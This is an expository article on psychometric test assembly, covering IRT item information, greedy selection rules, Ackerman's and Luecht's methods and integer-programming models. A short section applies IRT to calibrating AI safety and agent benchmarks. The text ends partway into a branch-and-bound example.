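# Greedy and linear-programming test assembly, and its use in choosing AI evaluation suites

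## Item banks, measurement precision and the selection problem

Test assembly is the selection of test questions from a larger stock with known statistical properties. Testing agencies use it to produce exams for schools, university admission and professional licences. A test has to measure precisely at the levels of ability that matter for its purpose and satisfy rules on content, length and cost. Greedy methods choose the questions one at a time, while linear-programming methods, which psychometricians borrowed from industrial planning in the 1980s, choose them all at once. Researchers now apply the statistics behind both approaches to AI models, often to work out which benchmark questions are worth running.

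An item is a single question or task with its own score, and an item bank is a stock of items from which tests are drawn. *Achievement test construction using 0-1 linear programming* (Adema, Boekkooi-Timminga and van der Linden, 1991) describes a bank as a large computer-stored collection of items with accurate estimates of their measurement properties, and puts its typical size at 300 to 500 items. Banks came into use when agencies needed many tests of the same ability. As van der Linden (2005) recounts in *Linear Models for Optimal Test Design*, a psychologist who wanted one good test for one fixed population had no reason to write more items than that test required. This changed with yearly admissions tests and with teaching programmes in which each student moved at a different pace. Agencies began to write and try out items continuously and to draw each new test from the items then in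 the bank.

A test's blueprint is its set of requirements. In *Stochastic Constrained Test Assembly for AI-Enabled Assessment Systems*, von Davier (2026) uses a blueprint that sets the number of items, the number from each content category, limits on difficulty, and a cap on how often any one item may appear across tests.

Each item is either in the test or out of it, so a bank of 500 items allows 2^500 different tests. That number has 151 digits, and no computer could list them all. Theunissen's *Some Applications of Optimization Algorithms in Test Design and Adaptive Testing* shows how little the obvious restrictions help. A constructor who wants a hard test might keep only the 100 most difficult items, which leaves 2^100 possibilities. Fixing the length at 50 items and keeping the whole bank leaves about 2 × 10^69. Both restrictions together leave about 10^29, which would take a machine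 checking a billion tests a second some three trillion years. Even with a detailed blueprint, von Davier counts roughly 10^68 admissible 40-item tests in a bank of 1,000. The constructor needs a way to find a good test without checking most of the bad ones, which requires a number for what each item contributes.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The older item statistics are the proportion of test-takers who answer an item correctly and the correlation between success on the item and total score. Both depend on who takes the test. An item looks easy in a strong class and hard in a weak one, as Hambleton and Jones (1993) explain in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*. Item response theory (IRT) removes this dependence, as long as its model fits the data, by placing people and items on one scale. A test-taker's position on that scale is called their ability,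 written θ. The scale's zero point and unit are conventions, and most values in practice lie between −3 and +3.

In the two-parameter logistic model, the probability that a test-taker of ability θ succeeds on an item is

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of success is one half, so it has the same units as θ. The discrimination a sets how steeply the chance of success rises around that point. For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a test-taker at θ = −1 succeeds 18 percent of the time and a test-taker at θ = 1 succeeds 82 percent of the time. With a = 0.5, those figures would be 38 and 62 percent, and a single answer would be much less useful for telling the two test-takers apart. The Rasch model, or one-parameter model, is the special case in which all items have the same discrimination.

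Multiple-choice items raise a complication, because people who know nothing still get some of them right. The three-parameter model therefore adds a guessing parameter c, the chance of success at very low ability:

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Calibration means estimating a, b and c from the responses of earlier test-takers. According to Hambleton and Jones, it generally needs a sample of more than 500 people.

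### Item information and the standard error

IRT measures an item's contribution to precision by its Fisher information, a standard statistical measure of how much an observation narrows down an unknown quantity. Under the two-parameter model the item information at ability θ is

I(θ) = a² P(θ)(1 − P(θ)).

The product P(1 − P) is largest when success and failure are equally likely, and it shrinks towards zero as either outcome becomes nearly certain. An item therefore measures most precisely when the test-taker's ability equals the item's difficulty. For the item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a test-taker at θ = 0 has P = 0.5, and the information is 2.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5625. At θ = 2, the information from the same item is only 0.10.

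Test information is the sum of the information of the items in the test, and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately one over the square root of that sum. The table gives the item and test information for a five-item example in Baker's *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (2001), with the standard error calculated from the test information.

| Ability θ | Item 1 (b = −1, a = 2) | Item 2 (b = −0.5, a = 1.5) | Item 3 (b = 0, a = 1.5) | Item 4 (b = 0.5, a = 1.5) | Item 5 (b = 1, a = 2) | Test information | Standard error |
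|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.420 | 0.194 | 0.102 | 0.051 | 0.010 | 0.777 | 1.13 |
| −1 | 1.000 | 0.490 | 0.336 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 2.091 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.420 | 0.490 | 0.563 | 0.490 | 0.420 | 2.383 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.194 | 0.336 | 0.490 | 1.000 | 2.091 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.420 | 0.777 | 1.13 |

With a standard error of 0.65, about 68 percent of the estimates for people whose true ability is 0 would fall between −0.65 and 0.65. That is imprecise, as expected from five questions. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the information, halving it takes four times as much information.

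Discrimination is squared in the information formula, so an item with a = 2 gives as much information at its own difficulty as four items with a = 1 give at theirs. Two units away from its difficulty, however, the item with a = 2 gives 0.07 and an item with a = 1 gives 0.11, so no ranking of items by quality holds across the whole scale. Guessing lowers information at every ability level because a correct answer may be luck. For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1, Baker finds that a guessing parameter of 0.2 cuts information from 0.56 to 0.375 at θ = 1 and from 0.34 to 0.14 at θ = 0.

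### Why information adds up

The addition in the table depends on local independence, the assumption that among people of the same ability, success on one item is unrelated to success on another. The probability of a whole set of answers is then the product of the separate probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per item. Fisher information measures how sharply, on average, this sum curves around the true ability. Because the curvatures of the terms add, the information from the whole set is the sum of the information from each item.

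An item's information therefore does not depend on the other items in the test. The older statistics lack this property. Van der Linden points out that the classical discrimination index correlates an item with the total score on all the items in the test, so replacing one item changes the index of every other.

For selection the consequence is large. Give each item i a variable x_i that equals 1 if the item is in the test and 0 if it is out. The information of the test at some ability level is then

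I_1(θ)x_1 + I_2(θ)x_2 + … + I_N(θ)x_N,

where N is the size of the bank. The constructor can calculate every I_i(θ) from the calibrated parameters before choosing anything, so these are fixed numbers, and the expression is linear in the x's. Most blueprint rules are linear too. "Exactly nine items from this content category" says that the x's of the items in that category add up to nine. Cor, Alves and Gierl (2009), in *Three Applications of Automated Test Assembly within a User-Friendly Modeling Environment*, name the additivity of information as the property that makes automated assembly possible at all.

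Real tests can break the assumption, for example when several items refer to the same reading passage. A person who misreads the passage tends to miss those items together, and the sum counts the overlap between them twice. *Robust Automated Test Assembly for Testlet-Based Tests* (2017) cites findings that ignoring such groups overstated test information by 15 percent at some ability levels. The models above also assume that all items draw on one shared ability, which Hambleton and Jones call a strong assumption. When it fails, as with a vocabulary item and a geometry item, the information values can still be added, but the total no longer describes how precisely the test measures any one ability.

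### Targets

A target is the test information that the constructor wants at chosen ability levels, based on the standard error they will tolerate. A standard error of 0.5 requires information of 4, and one of 0.4 requires 6.25. Under the Rasch model with a = 1, an item supplies at most 0.25, so these targets require at least 16 and 25 items, respectively. Adema and colleagues find that specifying the target at three or four ability levels is usually enough, because information curves are smooth.

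The shape of the target depends on the decision the scores will inform. A pass/fail examination needs precision near the cutoff and hardly anywhere else, because a clear pass and a very clear pass lead to the same decision. Its target therefore peaks at the cutoff. A test that compares people across a wide range needs similar precision throughout, so its target is flat.

Baker's exercise in building a ten-item screening test shows that concentrating information near one ability level can reduce it elsewhere. The test is meant to identify students who need remedial teaching, with the cutoff at θ = −1. A first selection spreads the difficulties evenly from −1.8 to 0 and uses moderate discriminations between 1.0 and 1.5. By the formula above, its information at the cutoff is 3.5, for a standard error of 0.53. A second selection places the difficulties between −1.2 and −0.8 and uses discriminations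 of 1.6 to 1.9, which raises the information at the cutoff to 7.9 and lowers the standard error to 0.36. At θ = 1, however, the information drops from 1.3 to 0.9, even though every item in the second test is more discriminating than every item in the first.

Baker notes that a flat target information curve requires items with low to moderate discrimination and widely spread difficulties, but such items keep the whole curve low.

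### Greedy selection, integer programs and relaxations

If precision matters at only one ability level and the only constraint is test length, selection is easy. The constructor ranks the items by their information at that level and takes the highest-ranked ones until the test is full. No other test of the same length can be more precise at that level. Theunissen derives this method from a theorem by the mathematician George Dantzig.

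Greedy selection can fail to find the best test when precision matters at two ability levels. It adds at each step the item that most improves the chosen criterion, and never reconsiders an earlier pick. Suppose a test may hold only two of the five items in the table, and the goal is to make the lower of the two information values at θ = −1 and θ = 1 as high as possible. Greedy selection first picks item 3, which gives 0.336 at both levels, while any other single item gives less than 0.2 at one of them. The best second choice is item 2 or item 4, which raises the lower value to 0.530. But items 1 and 5 together give 1.071 at both levels, about twice as much. Greedy selection misses this pair because each item gives very little information at one of the two levels, so adding either one alone barely raises the lower value. The selection procedure that Frederic Lord published in 1977, based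 on an idea of Allan Birnbaum's, also adds items one at a time.

An integer program chooses all the items together. *IRT test assembly using genetic algorithms* (2004) lists the elements that all such assembly models share: decision variables (the x's), an objective to maximize or minimize, and restrictions. For the two-item test, the objective is to make a number y as large as possible. The restrictions are that the information is at least y at both θ = −1 and θ = 1, that the x's add up to 2, and that each x is 0 or 1. An exact solver returns items 1 and 5. Theunissen formulated the first model of this kind for tests in 1985.

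The problem is hard to solve because a test must consist of whole items. Solution time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, although Theunissen had not yet met a case where it became excessive. A computer can quickly solve the relaxation, which is the same problem with fractions of items allowed, even for a large bank. Every test of whole items is also a permitted solution of the relaxed problem, so the relaxed optimum is an upper bound on what such a test can reach. For a three-item test in the example, the relaxed solution takes items 1 and 5 whole and half each of items 2 and 4, and reaches 1.413 at both levels. Items 1, 3 and 5 reach 1.407, so a constructor who has found that test knows, without examining the others, that at most 0.006 remains to be gained.

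### AI models as test-takers

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) treated language models as examinees and the prompts of safety benchmarks as items. A safe response counted as a correct answer. For a harmful request that usually meant refusing, and for a harmless request that looked harmful it meant helping. They fitted the same two-parameter model, with the same information formula, to responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. Within every benchmark, the estimated discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten. Peak information is proportional to the square of discrimination, so the most discriminating prompts in a benchmark had about a hundred times the peak information of the least discriminating.

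Calibration here means estimating a question's parameters from the results of models that have already answered it. Notation varies slightly. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), for example, gives each question an easiness β, so its difficulty is −β.

For agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, each item is a whole task. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) treats an agent configuration as the test-taker, so its θ may reflect the tools and supporting software as well as the model. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of security tasks, gave every agent four attempts at each of 250 tasks and fitted a Rasch model to the number of successes, which places agents and tasks on one scale. Sixty-six of the tasks have difficulties above the strongest agent's ability, so the fitted model gives that agent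 less than an even chance on each.

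## Filling an information target one item at a time

### Selection by classical statistics

Item selection by numbers is older than item response theory. Sanders and Verschoor (1996), in *Parallel Test Construction Using Classical Item Parameters*, start from Harold Gulliksen's 1950 textbook, which gives each item three statistics. The difficulty is the proportion of people who answer the item correctly. The reliability index is the correlation between the item and the total score, multiplied by the item's standard deviation. The validity index replaces the total score with an outside criterion, such as later grades. Agencies almost never have criterion scores, so constructors usually try to make the test as reliable as possible instead. The common measure of reliability is coefficient alpha:

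α = n/(n − 1) × (1 − Σσ_i² / (Σσ_i r_i)²),

where n is the number of items, σ_i is the standard deviation of item i, and r_i is its correlation with the total score. The product σ_i r_i is the reliability index. For a test of fixed length, alpha rises when the item variances fall or the reliability indices grow. Gulliksen plotted every item with its reliability index on the horizontal axis and its variance on the vertical axis, and took items from the lower right-hand corner.

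Item difficulty depends on the purpose of the test. According to Hambleton and Jones, test constructors generally choose hard items to pick out a few scholarship winners, and items of medium difficulty within a narrow range to spread out a whole population.

Sanders and Verschoor replaced the graph with a greedy algorithm called Quick. It starts with the most discriminating item in the bank, then repeatedly adds the item that gives the test the highest alpha, provided the mean score and the content mix stay within set limits. When Quick builds several tests together, it adds the next item to the test with the lowest alpha. A second algorithm, Strong, also gives each of the other tests a matching item from the same content category, with similar difficulty and discrimination.

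Sanders and Verschoor tried both algorithms on simulated answers from 10,000 people to 500 items in four content categories, requiring a reliability of at least 0.90. Two tests with a mean score of about 60 percent needed 31 items each with either algorithm. Six such tests needed 42 items each with Quick and 43 with Strong, because the best items were spread over more tests. Computing time was negligible, which they consider the advantage of greedy algorithms when the restrictions are few and simple.

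The classical statistics limit this method. Item-total correlations change with the choice of items, so Sanders and Verschoor had to calculate them before selection began, with the whole bank treated as the test. Alpha is also a single number for a whole population, so a test constructor cannot use it to specify precision at a pass mark.

### Birnbaum's and Lord's procedure

Item information removes both limits. Hambleton and Jones break the procedure that Lord took over from Birnbaum into four steps:

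1. Set a target for the test information over the range of abilities that matters.
2. Select items whose information will fill the "hard-to-fill areas" under the target.
3. Recalculate the test information after each addition.
4. Continue until the test information approximates the target to a satisfactory degree.

In *Practical Applications of Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, Lord (1977) treated item selection for a conventional test as one of thirteen uses of the theory. In *A Model and Heuristic For Solving Very Large Item Selection Problems*, Swanson and Stocking (1993) trace the idea of building a test to meet a target back to Birnbaum and to Lord's 1980 book.

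Psychometricians disagree about what it means to meet the target. Hambleton and Jones ask only for a satisfactory approximation. De Gruijter's *Test Construction by Means of Linear Programming* (1990) defines the target as the minimum acceptable information and the goal as the shortest test that reaches it everywhere, with any amount of surplus allowed. Swanson and Stocking set an upper limit as well as a lower one, so the constructor also has to avoid surplus information.

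The second step also leaves room for judgement. Hambleton and Jones illustrate it with a bank of twelve items and a target that peaks near θ = 1.0. They suggest starting with item 2, then item 1, two of the four items whose information curves they plot. Yet under the three-parameter model, with the customary scaling constant of 1.7, item 8 gives 2.1 units of information at θ = 1.0 and item 2 gives 0.7. If "hard to fill" means the place where the target is highest, item 8 should come first. The order makes no difference here, because the target is the information of all twelve items together and every order ends with the same test, but a constructor working with a bank of several hundred items needs a definite rule.

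An area can also be hard to fill because the bank has few items there. De Gruijter generated 500 Rasch items whose difficulties followed a normal distribution around 0, and required information of 16 (a standard error of 0.25) at eleven ability levels from −3 to 3. The shortest test had 193 items. Several had difficulties beyond ±3 because the bank had run out of items just inside that range, which give more information at all eleven levels. De Gruijter then lowered the requirement to 12 at the two ends, while still requiring the total over the eleven levels to be at least as high as before, and the test shrank to 143 items. He used linear programming, but a shortage of items at the ends of the scale affects greedy selection too, so the constructor can save more items by reconsidering the target than by refining the selection rule.

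Baker goes beyond greedy selection by letting the constructor exchange some of the test's items for others in the bank if the test does not meet its design goals.

### When ranking the items is enough

Greedy selection needs no revision when precision matters at one ability level and the only limit is the number of items. Dantzig's theorem, which Theunissen applied to test design in 1986, explains why. The theorem concerns the knapsack problem, in which each object has a value and a weight, and the goal is to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. If objects can be divided, the best solution is to take them in order of value per unit of weight, highest first, until the knapsack is full. Only the last object may have to be cut.

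In test assembly, an item's value is its information at the one ability level of interest. If the only limit is the number of items, every item has a weight of 1, so ranking by value per unit of weight is the same as ranking by information. A limit of 40 items leaves room for exactly 40 whole items, so the last one doesn't have to be cut, and the solution that allows fractions of items is also the best test of whole items.

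Swapping items shows the same result directly. If a 40-item test leaves out one of the 40 most informative items, it must contain an item ranked below them. Replacing that item with the omitted one cannot lower the test information, and repeating such swaps leads to the top 40. The same argument shows that taking items in descending order of information until the total reaches a target gives the shortest test that meets the target at one level.

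Both conditions matter. Suppose the test is limited to ten minutes instead of a number of items. One item gives 0.7 units of information and takes six minutes, while two others each give 0.5 units and take five minutes. The first gives the most information per minute, but choosing it leaves too little time for either of the others, so the test ends with 0.7 units. Choosing both five-minute items gives 1.0. Dantzig's ranking would fill the four minutes left after the first item with four-fifths of another, but a test can't include part of an item.

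Simple content quotas cause fewer problems. If each item belongs to exactly one category and the blueprint fixes the number from each, the constructor can still obtain the best test at one ability level by ranking the items within each category and taking the top ones. If categories overlap, this method can miss the best test, and constructors then need other methods.

### Two ability levels

Theunissen describes a common situation in which one ability level is not enough. Dantzig's theorem applies if an examination uses a single cutoff to separate people who have mastered a subject from those who have not. But content specialists may prefer to name two levels: one at or below which a person has clearly not mastered the subject, and a higher one at or above which a person clearly has. The test should then be precise at both levels, and a single ranking of the items is no longer enough.

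Greedy selection, which can miss the best test of a fixed length, can also make a test longer than it needs to be. Suppose the target is information of 1.0 at each of two ability levels, the aim is to reach it with as few items as possible, and the bank has three items:

- Item A gives 0.6 at the lower level and 0.6 at the upper level.
- Item B gives 1.0 at the lower level and 0.1 at the upper level.
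- Item C gives 0.1 at the lower level and 1.0 at the upper level.

A natural rule is to add the item with the largest gain toward the target, summed over the two levels, with no credit for information beyond the target. Item A gains 1.2, and items B and C gain 1.1 each, so the rule adds A first, which leaves each level 0.4 short. Item B would now gain only 0.4 at the lower level, because the rest of its information there exceeds the target, and 0.1 at the upper level. Item C would gain the same total of 0.5. Whichever of them is added second, one level is still 0.3 short, so the rule adds the third item too. Yet B and C alone give 1.1 at both levels, which meets the target without A.

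Verstralen, who worked with Theunissen, devised a rule that finds the shorter test. It goes as follows:

1. Rank all the items separately at each ability level by their information there.
2. Find the level with the largest remaining need.
3. Take the highest-ranked item at that level, remove it from all the rankings and add it to the test.
4. Subtract its information from the need at every level, and return to step 2 if any need remains.

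Both levels need 1.0 at the start. If the rule begins with the lower level, it selects item B, which leaves a need of 0 at the lower level and 0.9 at the upper. The upper level now has the larger need, so the rule selects item C next.

| Items added | Largest gain: item | Information at the two levels | Verstralen's rule: item | Information at the two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.6 and 0.6 | B | 1.0 and 0.1 |
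| 2 | B | 1.6 and 0.7 | C | 1.1 and 1.1 |
| 3 | C | 1.7 and 1.7 | – | – |

Theunissen reported in 1986 that Verstralen's rule had so far reached the optimum or come very close to it, and that nobody yet knew whether it always would. A small change to the example shows that it does not. Suppose item B gives 0.7 at the lower level and 0.1 at the higher, item C gives 0.1 and 0.7, and there is a second item identical to A. The two A items together give 1.2 at both levels, which is enough, and the largest-gain rule picks them. Verstralen's rule picks B first, because no other item gives as much at the lower level, and then C. Both levels are still 0.2 short, so it needs a third item.

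Both rules can miss the optimum. The largest-gain rule tends to select items that are moderately useful at every level, even when two items that are each very useful at a different level would do better together. Verstralen's rule selects items only by what they add at the level with the largest shortfall, and ignores what they add elsewhere. Verstralen's method reached the optimum more often with backtracking, which means undoing earlier choices and trying others. In a large bank, later picks can often make up for an early mistake, so the loss is likely to be smaller than one item in three. To judge how large the loss is, the constructor needs a bound such as the one from the relaxation, because a greedy rule does not provide one.

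### Surplus information and Ackerman's method

In the first version of the example, the largest-gain rule ended with 1.7 at levels where the target was 1.0. For a single test, the only harm from this surplus is the extra item, but the surplus matters more to an agency that builds many tests from one bank. Swanson and Stocking give two reasons for capping test information. Forms meant to be parallel should measure equally well, so a form much more precise than the others is a defect. Also, without a cap, selection tends to use up the bank's most informative items first, so test quality declines over time.

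The ACT programme, which runs a US college admission test, develops six parallel forms a year. In *An Alternative Methodology for Creating Parallel Test Forms*, Ackerman (1989) designed a greedy method for this kind of production. He objected that mathematical programming required formidable computation, particularly as the number of forms and content areas grew. His program, TESTGEN, keeps the items sorted by information value. It compares the information curves of the unfinished forms with the target curve and uses the differences to choose the next items. Ackerman concentrated on the mathematics test and called the results quite promising.

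Selecting items one at a time tends to overshoot the target if each step picks the most informative item at the ability level with the largest gap. If that level needs only 0.2 more information and the item adds 1.0, the test ends up 0.8 above the target there. The item also adds information at neighbouring levels, which may already have reached their targets.

Luecht and Hirsch (1992), in *Item selection using an average growth approximation of target information functions*, used a moving average instead. At each step, the constructor divides the remaining distance to the target by the number of items still to be chosen, which gives the average amount each should contribute. The constructor then picks the item whose information comes closest to that average across all ability levels. If a 40-item test needs information of 21.3 at some level, the first item should supply about 0.53. If the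 first ten items supply 8.0, the other thirty have to supply 13.3, and the average falls to 0.44. An item that supplies 2.0 at that level is a poor choice, so it stays in the bank for a test that needs it.

Luecht and Hirsch tried their algorithms on an ACT mathematics test, generating six forms, each fitted to an existing target test, with subsets of items designated by content. They reported that the forms reliably fit the target in item parameters, test information and expected score distribution. The score distribution matters because forms with equal information can still differ in difficulty, in which case the same number of correct answers would mean different things on different forms.

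The moving average corrects the overshoot, but selection remains greedy. In the original three-item example with the length fixed at two, each item needs to supply an average of 0.5 at each level. Item A gives 0.6 at both levels, which is the closest match, so it is chosen first. Adding either B or C then gives a total of 1.6 at one level but only 0.7 at the other, which misses the target. B and C together would have met it.

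### Six ACT forms by mathematical programming

Adema (1990), in *Methods and Models for the Construction of Weakly Parallel Tests*, used the item bank that Ackerman had described to test Ackerman's objection about computation. The bank held 600 mathematics items, 520 of them from 13 earlier ACT tests. The blueprint required 40 items: 4 on arithmetic and algebraic operations, 14 on arithmetic and algebraic reasoning, 8 on geometry, 8 on intermediate algebra, 4 on number concepts and 2 on advanced topics. The information target covered six ability levels and peaked at 21.3 at θ = 0.8.

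Adema first built the six forms one after another, using mathematical programming to choose all the items of a form together and removing them from the bank before starting the next. Solving each problem exactly would have taken too long, so he solved the relaxation, which allows fractional values, kept the whole-number results, and searched only among the remaining items. Building all six forms took about two minutes on an IBM computer of the time. The first five came within 0.42 of the target at every θ level. The sixth was 0.93 too high at θ = 0 and 0.89 too low at θ = 0.8 because good items had become scarce.

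The sixth form's shortfall at θ = 0.8 makes little difference to the standard error, which is 0.221 instead of 0.217. The shortfall was larger in another run, where Adema set a higher target, equal to his estimate of the information the bank could supply to six forms on average. At θ = 0.8, the first five forms then gave between 24.8 and 25.7, and the sixth gave 22.5. At θ = −1.6, the first five gave between 2.2 and 2.5, and the sixth only 0.44, which raises the standard error there from about 0.65 to 1.5.

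Building the forms together avoided this decline. Adema selected one large test of 240 items and then divided it among the six forms with a greedy rule, under which the next item goes to the form that is furthest behind the others at any ability level. With the original target, the largest miss on any form was about 0.4, and the procedure took less than a minute. The greedy rule works well here because the 240 items are already suitable and only have to be divided among the forms. It requires content categories that do not overlap. The agency also has to know in advance how many forms it will need, and de Gruijter points out that such a plan cannot allow for items added to the bank later.

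## A 600-item language bank assembled by integer programming

Adema built the ACT forms by mathematical programming, an approach to test construction that Wendy Yen had suggested in 1983. Theunissen published the first worked-out model in *Binary Programming and Test Design* (1985).

### The shortest test that meets a target

Theunissen's constructor names K ability levels, θ_1 to θ_K, and states the information T(θ_k) wanted at each. As before, x_i is 1 if item i is in the test and 0 if it is out. The model is:

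minimize x_1 + x_2 + … + x_N

subject to I_1(θ_k)x_1 + I_2(θ_k)x_2 + … + I_N(θ_k)x_N ≥ T(θ_k) for each level k,

with every x_i equal to 0 or 1.

The objective is to minimize the number of items in the test. Each constraint requires the items' total information at one ability level to reach the target for that level. Theunissen describes this as a knapsack problem, where the aim is to pack the lightest knapsack whose contents are worth at least a given amount. Here every item weighs the same, and the contents must reach a separate minimum value at each ability level.

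In the three-item example where the largest-gain rule used every item, the solution to the relaxation uses 1.73 items, consisting of all of item A and 0.36 each of items B and C. A real test has a whole number of items, so it needs at least two, and items B and C together are optimal.

The model sets no limit on surplus information. In a 1985 thesis, Ellen Timminga instead fixed the number of items and minimized how far the test's information exceeds its target. Theunissen reports that under the Rasch model, her objective took more items and selected markedly different ones. Under the three-parameter model, the two objectives gave very similar results.

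### Which ability levels to specify

The constraints apply only at the ability levels the test constructor chooses, so the information can fall below the target between them. Verstralen and Verhelst (1991), in *The Sample Strategy Of A Test Information Function In Computerized Test Design*, find that constraining about five levels between −2 and 2 prevents serious dips under the Rasch model, because the information from a Rasch item falls gradually on either side of its difficulty. More discriminating items have narrower information curves. To show the effect, they required information of 30 at θ = −1 and θ = 1 and found the shortest test from artificial banks with unlimited items at difficulties −1, 0 and 1. The table gives their test lengths, with the information at θ = 0 calculated from the item formula.

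| Discrimination of every item | Items in the shortest test | Information at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 | 38.3 |
| 2 | 57 | 23.9 |
| 3 | 28 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.09 |

When items have a discrimination of 1, the shortest test consists entirely of items with difficulty 0. At higher discriminations, about half of its items have difficulty −1 and half have difficulty 1, which leaves a gap in the middle.

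Verstralen and Verhelst calculate that a person at θ = 0 gets exactly two of the four items right with a probability of 0.9987, and that two right answers give an ability estimate of exactly 0. The test's information at θ = 0 is only 0.09, which implies a standard error of 3.4, but the usual formula for the standard error is an approximation for long tests and fails badly here. The four items reliably sort people into a low, a middle and a high group, although they can't distinguish between two people in the middle group. Verstralen and Verhelst therefore advise test constructors who want to classify people to specify the information at the boundaries between the classes, instead of at an ability typical of each class.

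### A fixed length and a relative target

Adema and colleagues point out two practical drawbacks of the minimum-length model. The constructor has no control over the length of the test, and has to state the target in units of information, which few people can judge directly. The maximin model, which van der Linden and Ellen Boekkooi-Timminga proposed in 1989, avoids both. The constructor fixes the number of items, n, and gives only the relative amount of information wanted at each level, r_k. The model is:

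maximize z

subject to I_1(θ_k)x_1 + I_2(θ_k)x_2 + … + I_N(θ_k)x_N ≥ r_k z for each level k,

x_1 + x_2 + … + x_N = n,

with z at least 0 and every x_i equal to 0 or 1.

A test designer can obtain the r's by drawing the ability scale as a line, marking some levels on it, and asking the constructor to distribute 100 chips over them in proportion to the information wanted at each level. The number of chips at a level is its r_k, and z is the lowest information per chip at any of the marked levels.

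Suppose the constructor puts 20 chips at θ = −1, 60 at θ = 0 and 20 at θ = 1, and a candidate test gives information of 5, 9 and 6 at these levels. The information per chip is 0.25, 0.15 and 0.30, so z, the smallest of these, is 0.15. Only a test with more information at θ = 0 can raise it. Doubling the chips at every level would halve z without changing the best test, so the constructor never has to think in units of information.

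Some constructors want an absolute target, for instance because a regulator has set a standard of precision. For them, Adema and colleagues mention a method by Kelderman that converts information into the standard error of the difference between two test-takers. If both have an ability at which the test information is 8, that standard error is 0.5.

### Blueprint rules as linear constraints

The rest of the blueprint goes into the same program. The examples below are for a language test. The first four rules take their form from Adema and colleagues, and the last two from Theunissen.

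| Rule | Linear constraint |
|---|---|
| Exactly 14 vocabulary items | the x's of the vocabulary items add up to 14 |
| At most 1,500 seconds, if item i takes t_i seconds | t_1x_1 + t_2x_2 + … + t_Nx_N ≤ 1500 |
| At most one of items 1, 2 and 3 | x_1 + x_2 + x_3 ≤ 1 |
| Items 21, 22 and 23 all in or all out | x_21 + x_22 + x_23 = 3x_21 |
| Item 31 only if item 30 is also in the test | x_31 ≤ x_30 |
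| Twice as many grammar items as vocabulary items, at any test length | the grammar x's add up to twice the sum of the vocabulary x's |

Test constructors need to make items mutually exclusive when one contains a clue to another's answer, or when a bank holds several arithmetic problems that differ only in their numbers. They need to keep items together when test-takers must use their answers to earlier questions to solve a later one. The right-hand side of the all-or-none constraint is 3 if item 21 is in the test, so all three items must be in, and 0 if item 21 is out, so the other two must be out as well.

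Categories may overlap. Adema and colleagues give the example of an item bank for French that a test constructor can divide by content (vocabulary, grammar, reading), by format (multiple choice, completion) and by the kind of thinking required (knowing facts, applying rules, evaluating). Ranking the items within each category then no longer works, because each item counts towards three quotas. An integer program can handle the overlap with one constraint for each quota.

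Adema and colleagues also remark that content quotas don't affect accuracy if all the items in the bank measure one ability. In their view, the quotas only satisfy the wishes of the test constructors. Ronald Hambleton, in the foreword to van der Linden's book, instead considers content central to defending tests that decide who may practise a profession. The formula for the standard error supports Adema and colleagues on accuracy, since it contains no content labels. But a licensing board could hardly defend a medical examination with no questions on drug doses, even if its standard error were very small.

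Hambleton recalls being fascinated that test developers could write almost any requirement as a linear equation or inequality. Some developers feared losing control of their tests, but later found they could treat the computer's selection as a first draft for a committee to revise.

### The English test

Adema and colleagues demonstrated the maximin model on a simulated bank of 600 English items. All the items fit the Rasch model, with difficulties drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each item takes between 20 and 60 seconds. The bank has 200 items each on vocabulary, grammar and reading comprehension, and in each group half are multiple-choice and half are essay items. The blueprint requires:

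- approximately equal information at θ = −1, 0 and 1
- 14 vocabulary, 16 grammar and 10 reading items
- 16 multiple-choice and 24 essay items
- a total time of at most 1,500 seconds
- no more than one of the first ten items, which cover the same topic.

This is an integer program with 600 yes-or-no variables, the variable z and ten constraints. Three constraints require the information at −1, 0 and 1 to be at least z, since equal information means that every r_k is 1. Three more set the content quotas, two set the format quotas, one sets the time limit, and one covers the shared topic. The essay quota is redundant, because the content quotas add up to 40 items and 16 of those are multiple-choice. The time limit does restrict the choice, since items take 40 seconds on average and 40 picked at random would take about 1,600 seconds.

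The relaxation reached z = 7.861, and the best test of whole items that Adema and colleagues found reached 7.859. That test has information of 7.859 at θ = −1 and θ = 1 and 9.982 at θ = 0, which gives standard errors of 0.36 and 0.32, respectively. On a DEC-2060 computer, the relaxation took 16.7 seconds and the search for whole items took another 9.8 seconds.

These values also imply that nearly all the items in the English test have difficulties close to 0. A Rasch item of difficulty 0 gives information of 0.1966 at both −1 and 1, and no other difficulty gives a higher average over the two levels. Forty such items would give 7.864 at both levels and 10 at θ = 0, and the English test comes within 0.2 percent of those figures. The blueprint barely reduced the test's information, because a bank like this has about 95 items with difficulties between −0.2 and 0.2, spread over all the categories.

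The constructor asked for equal information at the three levels but got 27 percent more at the middle one, because the r's in the maximin model set only minimums, which the solver can exceed. With chips in the proportions 20, 60 and 20, the best items would again be those near difficulty 0. A Rasch item's information curve is so wide that one group of items can serve all three levels. If the levels had been −2, 0 and 2, the solver would have had to choose items with more varied difficulties. An item of difficulty 0 gives information of only 0.105 at each outer level, while a pair of items at −2 and 2 gives an average of 0.134 per item there.

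This makes the English test an easier problem than you might expect with 600 variables. A patient test constructor could have chosen items near difficulty 0 by hand, working within the quotas and the time limit, and might have come close to the same result. They would not have known how close without the bound of 7.861 from the relaxation.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is the standard way to get from the relaxation to whole items. Baker's five-item example is small enough to follow in full. The task is to choose the three items that maximize the lower of the information values at θ = −1 and θ = 1.

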